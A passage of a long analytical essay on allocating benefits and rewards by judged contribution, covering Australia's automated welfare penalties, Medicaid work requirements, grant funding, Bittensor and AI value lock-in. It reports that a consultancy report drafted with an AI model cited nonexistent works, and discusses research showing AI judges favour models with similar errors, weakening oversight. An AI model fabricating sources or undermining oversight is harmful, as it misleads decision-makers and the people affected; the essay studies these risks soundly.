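About a million people on Australian benefits must carry out set activities, according to the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group quoted in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The government calls these "mutual obligations", and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) converts many of them into points. Jobseekers normally need 100 points a month, including at least four job searches, according to DEWR's *Information about your points target*. They can carry over points worth up to half the target to the next month. These are some of the values in DEWR's *Points values for tasks and Activities in the Points Based Activation System*.

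| Activity | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting a job | 50 |
| Going to a job interview | 25 |
| Work for the Dole (a government work programme), over 15 hours a week | 20 a week |
| Volunteering arranged by a job agency, up to 15 hours a week | 15 a week |
| Watching a recorded webinar about jobs | 10, once a month |
| Applying for a job | 5 |
| Five hours of paid work | 5 |
| Five hours of volunteering arranged by the jobseeker | 5, up to 10 a month |

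A jobseeker who finds their own place helping in a school canteen for ten hours a week earns 10 points a month, the same as for watching the webinar. Four job applications bring the total to 30. The same canteen work would have earned 60 points over four weeks if an agency had arranged it, though the school would have received no more help. Someone who sends 20 job applications reaches 100 points without helping anyone. Now that AI can write applications in minutes, this is probably the easiest way to meet the target, whether or not any employer wants the applications.

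Agencies can raise the value of an activity or lower a person's target, so some canteen volunteers will do better than this. But the scheme mainly rewards looking for work, and gives little credit for helping others outside an official programme.

### From demerits to cancellation

The penalties come from the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018. For most jobseekers, a private or charitable job agency sets the tasks, decides whether someone had a valid reason for missing one, and records a demerit if it thinks they didn't. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the escalating penalties. It is the first of two reports by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government.

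After three demerits, the agency interviews the jobseeker to check that the tasks are within their abilities. After five, Services Australia, which pays benefits, checks again. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and reapply. A jobseeker with a partner received A$715.10 a fortnight in 2025, so the three penalties came to about A$358, A$715 and A$1,430. People leave the Penalty Zone after meeting every requirement for three months.

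Suspensions are much more common. Jobseekers outside the Penalty Zone have five working days to give a reason or get back in touch before a suspension takes effect, but those inside it lose their payment immediately. Payments usually resume, with back pay, once the person complies. The Antipoverty Centre's *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence* reports nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025. They affected more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people with requirements, even though computer problems had put penalties on hold for part of that time.

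The software follows fixed rules, so it is simpler than an AI judge, but both depend on what other people have recorded. The records in Australia were often wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27 per cent of them, about 4,900, after talking to the jobseeker. The most common reasons were medical conditions and confusion about what the person had to do, at 21 per cent each. Because suspension came before the investigation, many of these people had probably lost their payments, at least for a while, over something officials later excused.

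The earlier demerits get less scrutiny, and jobseekers cannot formally appeal against them. In a desk review of a selection of these demerits, DEWR removed almost one in five.

In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 jobseekers and found that 51 per cent could not meet the requirements their agencies had set. In 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was something the jobseeker had only just disclosed. In the cases the Ombudsman's staff examined, the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and whether they would share personal details with a stranger. Someone too ashamed to mention a violent partner would appear from their file not to have bothered to turn up.

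### One word in the law

Until April 2022, Australian officials had to cancel the payment of anyone who reached the third penalty without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the rule so that officials would consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

The software stayed the same after the amendment. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect what officials already did. An official still decided whether the jobseeker had an excuse, but once the official recorded a failure, the system cancelled the payment automatically. The system had unlawfully cut off 964 people by the time DEWR's head paused these cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost payments automatically under a related power after the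 pause.

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of the 964, compared with about 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness. The written rules are the same for everyone, so the gap probably arose earlier, when agencies set tasks and decided whose reasons were valid. The published figures can't show how much each of these steps contributed.

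Testing the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification was out of date. An AI allocator could fail in the same way if its members amend the criterion and the model keeps applying the old one.

DEWR also paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system. Deloitte concluded that it could not vouch for the system's decisions and that the software's logic did not match the law. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee, after an academic noticed that the firm's report cited nonexistent works and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. DEWR said the recommendations still stood. The Ombudsman reached its finding about the 964 people independently of Deloitte, by comparing the law with what the two agencies had done.

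### Compensation and the return of penalties

DEWR first contacted the 964 people in June 2025, eleven months after the pause. By 1 December, 604 of them had received A$872,963.80 in total, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. That is an average of about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' payment.

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. This makes sense if compensation should cover only the loss the error caused, but it required the department to guess, up to three years later, what an official would have decided. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair, partly because people who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make another claim and find old records to support it.

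Many more people may have a claim to compensation. Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). In its reports, the Ombudsman did not investigate a separate power to cancel the payment of anyone who fails to get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension, though it knew of concerns about that power. DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026.

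Since 26 October 2026, DEWR has again been able to cancel payments under that four-week rule and suspend people who refuse suitable work. DEWR's head, Duggan, announced the return of both powers that August in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. The penalty applied to the 964 people remains on hold until early 2027, when DEWR expects to have human decision-makers in place. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that they will consider matters such as homelessness and family violence before cutting anyone off.

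The power that returned first affects far more people. The Antipoverty Centre says it led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause, while the unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people, ran at about 440 a year. Some of the 80,000 had probably found jobs and stopped replying, so cancellation did them little harm. Others may have been in hospital or without a working phone, and software that records only the lack of a reply can't tell the two groups apart. The Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) objects that these cancellations need no human oversight. Duggan promised extra safeguards and better guidance for decision-makers. A set of digital protections required by the 2022 law was still in draft in late October 2026.

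### Eighty hours a month for Medicaid

A similar condition will apply to health insurance in the United States. From 1 January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they spend 80 hours a month on work, study, community service or a work programme. Congress passed the requirement in July 2025, and CMS (2026), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, published an interim rule in June 2026 on how states must apply it. The requirement mainly affects adults who became eligible when states expanded Medicaid. About 20 million people were in this group in 2025.

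The exemptions cover parents of children aged 13 or under, people who are pregnant or medically frail, and several other groups, according to *Implementing Community Engagement Requirements in Medicaid* (2026) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the programme. People also comply if they earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 times the federal minimum hourly wage of $7.25. Someone paid $20 an hour earns that in 29 hours, while a food bank volunteer has to do 80 hours and may have to prove it.

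States must first check data they can already get, such as payroll records, and ask the person only if those data aren't enough. If a state still can't confirm that someone complied, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply. Anyone who can't show that they complied or are exempt loses coverage by the end of the following month. They may reapply at any time, but they can't get the tax credits that make private insurance affordable.

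States must check people when they apply and when they renew, which will be every six months for most of this group, and may check more often. Checking all 20 million people with 99 per cent accuracy would produce 400,000 errors a year with two checks each and 2.4 million with twelve. Exemptions will reduce the number of people to check, but 99 per cent accuracy is optimistic for data on irregular work.

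Private companies do much of this work. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that 25 states had contracts with Deloitte for eligibility systems, and Equifax sells payroll records that states can use to confirm earnings. A contractor can't determine whether someone complied if it has a financial relationship with the insurers that run Medicaid plans in that state. Older federal rules also reserve eligibility decisions for government agencies. Companies can therefore supply software that gathers and matches records, and possibly AI that reads payslips, but the state is responsible for the decision. These rules don't require a caseworker to read the file before the state sends a notice.

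CMS also wants states' decisions to be auditable. Decisions would be hard to audit if they came from a language model whose answers changed from one run to the next, as happened when models ranked homeless households in St. Louis.

The Congressional Budget Office expects Medicaid's work requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034 and to save the federal government $326 billion. The government saves money when someone loses coverage even if the state removed them by mistake, so the savings don't measure how often states make errors. Congress did not require anyone to evaluate the policy, and MACPAC has recommended that CMS publish a plan to measure its effects on employment and health.

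### What happened in Arkansas

Arkansas tried a similar rule for Medicaid in June 2018, starting with adults aged 30 to 49. They had to complete 80 hours of work or other approved activities a month and report those hours through a website, unless the state's data exempted them from reporting. Anyone who missed the requirement for three months lost coverage for the rest of the calendar year. By December, more than 18,000 people had lost Medicaid. A federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

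Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states for *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas* (2019). The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who had no insurance rose from 10.5 per cent in 2016 to 14.5 per cent in 2018. Employment did not rise significantly compared with the other states. More than 95 per cent of the people targeted by the work requirement already met it or should have been exempt, and about a third had heard nothing about it.

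Over 95 per cent of people already complied or were exempt, so fewer than 50 in every 1,000 could have changed their behaviour in the way the state wanted, but all 1,000 were at risk of a mistake. The trial was short and the survey could have missed a small rise in employment, but a follow-up in 2020 still found no gain after 18 months. Most of the lost coverage had returned once the court stopped the scheme. Among people who had lost Medicaid, about half reported serious problems with medical debt, and 64 per cent had put off taking medicine because of the cost.

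Georgia's scheme, which began in 2023, required new applicants to meet the condition before getting coverage. The state expected 25,000 people to enrol in the first year, but only 4,300 of 26,000 applicants did. Georgia has since reduced how often people must report.

### Who people think deserves help

*Who Should Get What, and Why?* (2000), by the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot, helps explain why voters support conditions like these. It identifies five things people consider when they judge whether someone deserves help. The examples in the table come from the Australian and American rules.

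| Criterion | What people ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Is it their own fault? | Australia excuses people who were too ill to attend |
| Attitude | Are they grateful and cooperative? | Australian jobseekers must behave appropriately at appointments |
| Reciprocity | Have they given something back? | 80 hours a month for Medicaid |
| Identity | Are they one of us? | Medicaid's rules on citizenship and immigration |
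| Need | How badly off are they? | Income limits in both countries |

In a later study of 23 European countries, van Oorschot found the same order of sympathy almost everywhere. People were most concerned about the elderly, followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and lastly immigrants. Old people do well on nearly every criterion, since they didn't choose to age and most have worked and paid taxes.

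People have strong opinions about who deserves welfare, but those opinions depend on what they know about the recipient. In *Crowding Out Culture* (2014), Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked Americans and Danes about welfare. Danes were generally more supportive, but the difference between the countries almost disappeared when the researchers described a particular recipient in two sentences as either unlucky or lazy.

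A system that rewards contribution judges people by reciprocity and largely ignores the other four criteria. That may be reasonable for a bonus, but unemployment pay and Medicaid exist because people are in need. If they add a contribution test, the people most likely to lose benefits are those with the least to give, who often have the greatest need. Karl was in that position in the flower game, where his share fell to zero and he had nothing left to return.

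### Language models as judges of deservingness

Research on related decisions gives some reason to doubt that a language model would apply these criteria more consistently than a human official, who can apply them badly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), John Dickerson and colleagues had models choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits (which people often treat as within a patient's control) and other traits. The models weighted these traits very differently from the people they were compared with. They also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin, whereas people often did. Further training on a small number of examples often brought the models closer to human choices.

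In benefits decisions, a model's lack of hesitation may matter more than the different weights it applies, because nobody has a reason to call the jobseeker if the model always gives an answer. An official who can't decide whether an excuse is reasonable may call back, and in Australia 27 per cent of alleged failures were overturned after those conversations.

A person's identity can also influence a model when nobody has mentioned it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), asked models for a verdict in an imaginary criminal trial, based on statements unrelated to the crime in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. These models are now old, but training that made them more polite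 about Black people when asked directly had not removed the bias. An agency would need to test for this bias before letting any model read people's explanations for missing an appointment.

### The case for conditions

Defenders of conditions have serious arguments. CMS points to evidence that people with stable employment tend to be healthier, and says that work and volunteering can relieve isolation. It also acknowledges that good health makes it easier to work. The link between work and health therefore doesn't show that threatening someone's insurance will make them healthier.

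Better support comes from trials of welfare programmes. In the 1990s, the US government's National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies randomly assigned single parents to compulsory work programmes or a comparison group. Most programmes raised employment and earnings, but the gains faded within five years, and total income barely changed because benefits fell as earnings rose. In Switzerland, Patrick Arni and colleagues found in 2013 that sanctions got unemployed people into jobs faster, but the jobs paid less and did not last as long.

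So penalties can push people into work. But these programmes dealt with cash benefits, and many of the American ones provided training or help with finding a job. The results look worse when a work requirement comes with little help. *Employed in a SNAP?* (2023), by Colin Gray and colleagues, examined work requirements for food assistance in Virginia. The requirements cut participation by 53 per cent among the adults they applied to, with no detectable effect on employment, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out.

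Another argument is that taxpayers may be willing to fund benefits only if recipients do something in return, so a harsh condition could protect a programme that voters would otherwise cut. KFF, an American health research organisation, found in 2025 polls that about six in ten adults supported work requirements for Medicaid. Support dropped to about a third when pollsters said that most people on Medicaid already work and many could lose coverage over paperwork. It rose to over three quarters when they said that the requirements could save Medicaid for groups such as the elderly and disabled. Voters seem to support asking recipients for something in return, but object to people losing benefits by mistake.

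In 1996 the US Congress imposed strict work requirements on cash welfare, and some supporters hoped this would make the public more willing to help the poor. Joe Soss and Sanford Schram, in *A Public Transformed?* (2007), found that opinion had barely changed. Such conditions may still have protected some programmes from deeper cuts, an effect that opinion polls can't show.

Automated checks spare people with good records the paperwork, as defenders also say. Arkansas used data it already held to excuse most people from reporting, and in the table of a million checks, 940,500 people would pass without filling in a form. But most of the Arkansans who did have to report failed to do so. People with regular payslips pass automatically, while people who have several short jobs, or who care for a neighbour without official status, still have to fill in the forms.

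An agency could keep the benefit by letting the software approve people but never reject them. In the million-person example, staff would have to examine 59,000 cases a month. At 15 minutes each, that is 14,750 hours, or about 100 full-time caseworkers. Staff would still miss the 500 people the software wrongly passed. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for someone to mention an illness or a violent partner.

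## Can the winners and the values become permanent?

Mistakes are harder to undo when the results of one round of rewards shape the next. An official who wrongly stops someone's payment can restart it the next month, but when each round affects the next, the same people may keep winning permanently, or the same idea of a good contribution may stay in force permanently. Either can happen without the other. A fund could pay the same ten software teams every year even though its board rewrites the criterion every spring. Another fund could reward only software for fifty years, with new teams winning each time.

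The winners are most likely to become permanent when the reward is money, data or computing power, because people can use these to earn more rewards.

### Research grants on either side of the line

The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who already have something receive more. The effect is hard to measure, because good researchers would win repeatedly even if one grant did not help them get another.

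In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch programme that gave €250,000 to researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. The funder ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a cutoff, so the people just above it had almost the same scores as the people just below.

| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
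| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. The first grant didn't noticeably improve their publications or citations, so it seems to have helped their careers more than their research.

Part of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied less often. If they had applied as often as the winners, and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15 per cent would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 per cent. The rest of the gap, from 15 to 26 per cent, arose because the winners succeeded more often when they applied. Bol and colleagues think the earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, though the winners may also have used the time and money to write better proposals.

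The effect looks smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Close to the funding line, 20 per cent of funded applicants later won another grant, compared with 18 per cent of unfunded ones, a gap that chance could explain. In a statistical model of all 109,624 applications, an average applicant had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29 per cent chance after losing. Reviewers did not give previous winners higher marks. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, which covers British medical grants, found that winners went on to raise more money but did not generally do better on academic measures, although women who won improved their citations more than women who lost.

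If discouragement causes most of the gap, funders can reduce it cheaply. Bol and colleagues suggest telling losers how close they came. An AI allocator could also score everyone whether or not they apply, so that nobody drops out after one rejection. But if the AI had access to records of past awards and treated them as evidence of merit, it could give previous winners an advantage that Traag and colleagues did not find among human reviewers.

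### Computing power, data and AI models

Public programmes allocate time on research computers partly by judged merit. In the United States, the ACCESS programme gives researchers a small allocation in return for a short description of their project, and asks for more evidence for larger requests. The Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards time on some of the world's fastest computers, and applicants must show that their software can use a large part of the machine. This requirement is sensible because it reduces waste, but it favours teams that have already had time on big machines to improve their software. The department also offers starter awards, which help newcomers prepare.

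Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found signs in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) that unequal computing power affects who does research. After 2012, when methods that need a lot of computing became dominant, large companies and elite universities increased their presence at major AI conferences, while the presence of less prestigious universities declined. Ahmed and Wahed could not rule out other causes, such as companies hiring professors.

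Data are different because one person can use them without leaving less for others. UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers, can approve any genuine researcher whose project serves the public interest, without ranking applicants against one another. A fund that allocates data by contribution score therefore creates an unnecessary shortage, unless it has to limit the number of users to protect privacy.

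AI companies also restrict their strongest models because a model that can find security holes helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. OpenAI has required organisations to prove their identity before using some advanced models, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, including companies and groups that maintain important software. These companies are judging trust rather than contribution, but trusted users can then do better work and build a stronger record. An independent programmer without a recognised employer may struggle to get access.

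Better models may also bring advantages outside research. Tomašev and colleagues expect personal AI agents to negotiate constantly, as trading programs do on stock markets, so a more capable agent's small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one.

### Bittensor: where rewards become votes

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. In March 2026 it had 128 sections called subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting the shapes of proteins, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). People called miners do the task, and validators score the results. The miners together receive 41 per cent of a subnet's new tokens, the validators together receive another 41 per cent, and the subnet's owner receives 18 per cent.

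Validators vote on the scores with their stake, the tokens they and their backers have locked up. Suppose one validator has 60 per cent of the stake and four others have 10 per cent each. The four score a miner's work at 0.8, and the large validator scores it at 0.2. The network takes the median weighted by stake, which is 0.2, and cuts the four higher scores to match. Validators also earn more when their scores are close to the median, so the four lose money by disagreeing even if they are right. The large validator earns more tokens and can stake them to gain more votes.

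Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed the network's records from March 2023 to February 2025. In the typical subnet, 1 per cent of accounts held 90 per cent of the stake and received 24 per cent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of accounts could have formed a majority. Miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with the network's own measure of how much validators trusted their work.

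Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives rewards. Rewards could also partly drive stake, since people who earn tokens can stake them, but that too would help early winners stay ahead. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in the same field, so they have some interest in finding fault. But they also report that older subnets were less concentrated than new ones, with concentration levelling off after about six months at roughly the level a dozen equal holders would produce.

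The criterion has changed often. Before February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among subnets. The network then based the division on the market price of each subnet's own token, and in November 2025 it switched to how much TAO people were moving into or out of each subnet, according to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*. Some subnets responded by spending their revenue on their own tokens to increase the inflow. Others cut payments to miners, who tend to sell what they earn. By April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99 per cent of the tokens meant for miners. Gaspar owns a business that benefits from interest in Bittensor, which makes these criticisms more credible.

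A network can also keep changing its criterion while the same people control the changes. In April 2026 Covenant AI, which ran some of the most valuable subnets, left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control, making changes alone and cutting off Covenant's token payments to punish it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves did not address the claims in his first posts afterwards. Gaspar writes that Steeves later dispelled many of them, but doesn't say which, and adds that the network aims to finish decentralising its governance by the end of 2026. People whose health insurance depends on a score can't go elsewhere as Covenant could.

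### When winners gain votes over the criterion

A criterion for judging contribution can become hard to change in at least four ways. The people it rewards may gain enough votes to keep it. Other people may conform to it until the data seem to prove it right. A fund may train new AI judges on the old judges' decisions. Or so many institutions may use the same AI model that nobody can find a different opinion.

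Suppose programmers hold 100 votes in a community and teachers hold another 100. The criterion favours programming, and rewards bring votes, so the programmers' votes grow by half each round, to 150 and then 225, while the teachers' stay at 100. The programmers' odds of control, meaning their votes divided by the teachers', also grow by half each round. The table shows their share of all votes.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
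|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' votes grow by half | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Programmers gain 50 votes a round | 50% | 60% | 67% | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Votes grow by half, then a lottery refills a fifth of seats | 50% | 58% | 64% | 68% | 71% | 73% |

After two rounds in which their votes grow by half, the programmers can change even rules that need a two-thirds majority. This result depends on votes growing in proportion to the votes people already have, like compound interest. If the programmers instead gain a fixed 50 votes a round, their share still rises, but more slowly. The model also assumes that all programmers vote for programming and that nobody new joins.

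The simplest way to stop this is to keep rewards and votes separate. Optimism gave every badgeholder one vote, so a large payment didn't bring more influence over the next round. A lottery that draws equally from both groups also helps, but it has to fill many seats. Refilling a fifth of them by lottery each round still leaves the programmers at about 76 per cent in the long run, while refilling half leaves them at about 59 per cent.

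### When the data start to agree

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. If a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it predicts they will default, the higher rate makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Let θ be a model and D(θ) the data that people produce once an institution uses it. The model is stable if

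θ minimises the average error on D(θ)

A stable model fits the data that it helped to produce, so retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, while γ and β describe the curvature of the error as the model and data change. For a model that forecasts one number and minimises squared error, the condition is that raising the forecast by one changes the real outcome by less than one.

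A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose volunteers in two towns, Ashby and Millbrook, would each do 10 hours a week without funding and 20 with it. A fund supports every town with a forecast of at least 15 hours. Because of luck in the old records, its first model forecasts 16 for Ashby and 14 for Millbrook. Ashby gets the money and does 20 hours, while Millbrook does 10. The retrained model forecasts 20 and 10 and is right every year from then on, so an audit of its forecasts would find no errors. The fund would never learn that Millbrook would also have done 20 hours with funding.

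The cut-off caused the problem, because a tiny change in the forecast moved the outcome by 10 hours. If funding instead rose gradually, each forecast hour might add half an hour to the 10 that people would do anyway. Ashby's forecast would then go from 16 to 18 to 19, and Millbrook's from 14 to 17 to 18.5, with both approaching 20. The fund could also keep the cut-off and support a few randomly chosen low-scoring towns to see what they do.

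The same thing can happen to a criterion. If a fund rewards logged hours, people who want to be seen as good citizens will choose work that they can log. After ten years, the records will show that the most committed people log the most hours. Anyone who suggests that unlogged work matters more will have little data, because fewer people will be doing that work and nobody will have recorded it.

### Training new judges on old judgements

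*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar loop between people and AI. People gather their own imperfect evidence about some quantity and also consult a shared AI, which learns from everyone's beliefs and tells them its overall view. They treat this view as independent evidence even though it contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence again and become more confident. The AI then learns from these more confident beliefs.

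With N participants, including the AI, the group almost certainly never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the result is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so old opinions count four times as heavily after each trip round the loop. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't keep up, so the errors in the earliest opinions become permanent. With both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, and the echoes fade before they can do any harm. Real people can also check facts elsewhere, which the model leaves out.

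Qiu and colleagues then had copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about contested questions, such as whether population decline is good. On all four questions, the group's views ended up close together near one end of the scale. These were copies of one language model told to trust the authority, and people may behave quite differently.

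Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They examined about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year, and measured how varied people's messages were on moral, political and religious subjects. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward on each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, though other measures of variety gave a less clear result for one of them. Among the heaviest users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two fell by more than chance could easily explain. Qiu and colleagues don't know what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. A fall in variety over a year also doesn't show that beliefs can become permanent.

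A fund could create a tighter feedback loop than a chatbot does, because it can train its next AI judge directly on its past awards. Suppose a human panel gives 20 per cent of its awards to teaching. An AI trained to match the panel slightly favours more common kinds of work, and gives teaching nine tenths of its previous share, or 18 per cent. If the fund trains the next model on those awards and the same thing happens, teaching gets 16.2 per cent. After ten models it gets about 7 per cent, although nobody decided to reduce its share. Stanford Impact Labs tested its system by checking whether it picked the projects that had won before. A fund that ran the same test on each new model would barely notice the change, because each model would agree closely with the last.

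### One model behind many judges

Trying another fund usually helps people whom one fund misjudges, as long as the funds make different mistakes. Suppose five funds each wrongly reject one good project in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one good project in 100,000 gets rejected by all five. If all five use the same model in the same way, one in ten does. If each fund has an even chance of repeating the previous fund's mistake, one in 160 does.

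Current models seem to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would produce a match 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A fund that used one company's model to check another's would therefore learn less than it expected.

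Better models may not help the people whom every system misjudges. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. They found that when one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether every system fails the same people, but this study did, though the systems it examined are older and simpler than language models.

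In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a scenario in which shared mistakes turn into a social score that nobody designed. They know of no welfare system that yet uses networks of interacting AI agents. In the scenario, one agency's AI marks a citizen as high risk because of something like a postcode. Other agencies receive the label without the reasons for it. Their own models, built on similar data, also rate the citizen as high risk, and each agency takes the agreement as confirmation. The citizen faces more checks and delays, and some people in this position stop applying for help. The agencies assume that fewer applications mean less need, and cut their budgets.

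People who depend on public services would also find it hardest to escape, because each programme they use adds to their records, while wealthier people can keep their AI agents away from official systems. Darius and colleagues base much of this on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. SyRI shows that the early steps are realistic, but also that people can interrupt the process, because campaigners took the government to court and a judge stopped the system in 2020. The scenario also depends on both agencies passing on labels without reasons and overworked staff accepting them.

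### The argument that values could last for ever

Some philosophers think AI could make a set of values permanent in a much stronger sense. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly against letting this happen in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

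1. AI systems could store a detailed set of values and copy it without errors.
2. They could apply those values to new situations as their founders intended, and correct any copy that drifted.
3. An institution run by such systems could become too powerful for rivals or disasters to remove.
4. Some group may want to do this and get the chance.
5. The values it chose would probably be wrong in important ways, as the values of every past society have been.
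6. People should therefore avoid locking in any values before they have had a long time to examine them.

The claim about storage is the easiest to accept, because computers already copy files almost perfectly. Preserving an interpretation is harder, since a fund could keep the words "benefit to others" for a century while its judges changed their minds about who the others are. When Du gave three AI models the same conflicts between people's preferences, the models differed in how often they followed each rule. Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution could keep its original AI systems and ask them about new cases, as if a court could still consult the people who wrote the constitution. That works only if the original systems had the right values, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

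The lock-in argument requires more power than a grant fund has, since a fund has competitors and its applicants can leave. A national government that ran all public benefits through one AI would come closer, but it would still face voters or foreign rivals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanent lock-in is possible, not that it is likely, and the case for worrying about it depends heavily on whether one group could become that dominant.

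The main objection is that laws and markets have always entrenched values, and those values still change. China's civil service examinations, for example, also rewarded people based on a score. From 1313 the government treated one scholar's commentaries on the Confucian classics as the standard for the examinations. Those who passed became officials, and some of them became examiners who judged the next generation by the same standard. This lasted almost 600 years without computers, but the government abolished the examinations in 1905, after military defeats by foreign powers convinced reformers that the country needed different skills.

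People who hold all the votes can also choose to share them. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted for it by about the same margin. The arithmetic of the programmers and teachers, by which a group with 100 per cent of the votes never loses control, holds only if people always vote for their own side.

Those who worry about lock-in can reply that AI might remove the causes of these changes. Younger Swiss men had replaced some of the older voters by 1971, whereas an AI judge doesn't retire. Countries would have less to learn from foreign rivals if they all used the same few models. Officials can force a government to reconsider a rule by refusing to carry it out, which software doesn't do. In Australia, welfare software went on applying a cancellation rule for two years after Parliament softened it.

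That error also ended, after people noticed it and a department head ordered a pause. Lock-in for a few years or decades is therefore a more realistic danger for today's allocators than permanent lock-in, though it would still be very serious for the people living under the wrong rule. Some entrenchment is good. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity, and few people want a fund to reopen the question of whether slavery is acceptable. It is much safer to fix a few limits on how a system may treat people than to fix a full account of what counts as a contribution.

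### Testing a criterion on the past

One way to test a fixed criterion is to ask how it would have scored people whose reputations later changed.

| Person | Verdict at the time | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Lay, who campaigned against slavery among Pennsylvania's Quakers | The Quakers expelled him in 1738 | Philadelphia's Quakers banned their members from owning slaves in 1776 |
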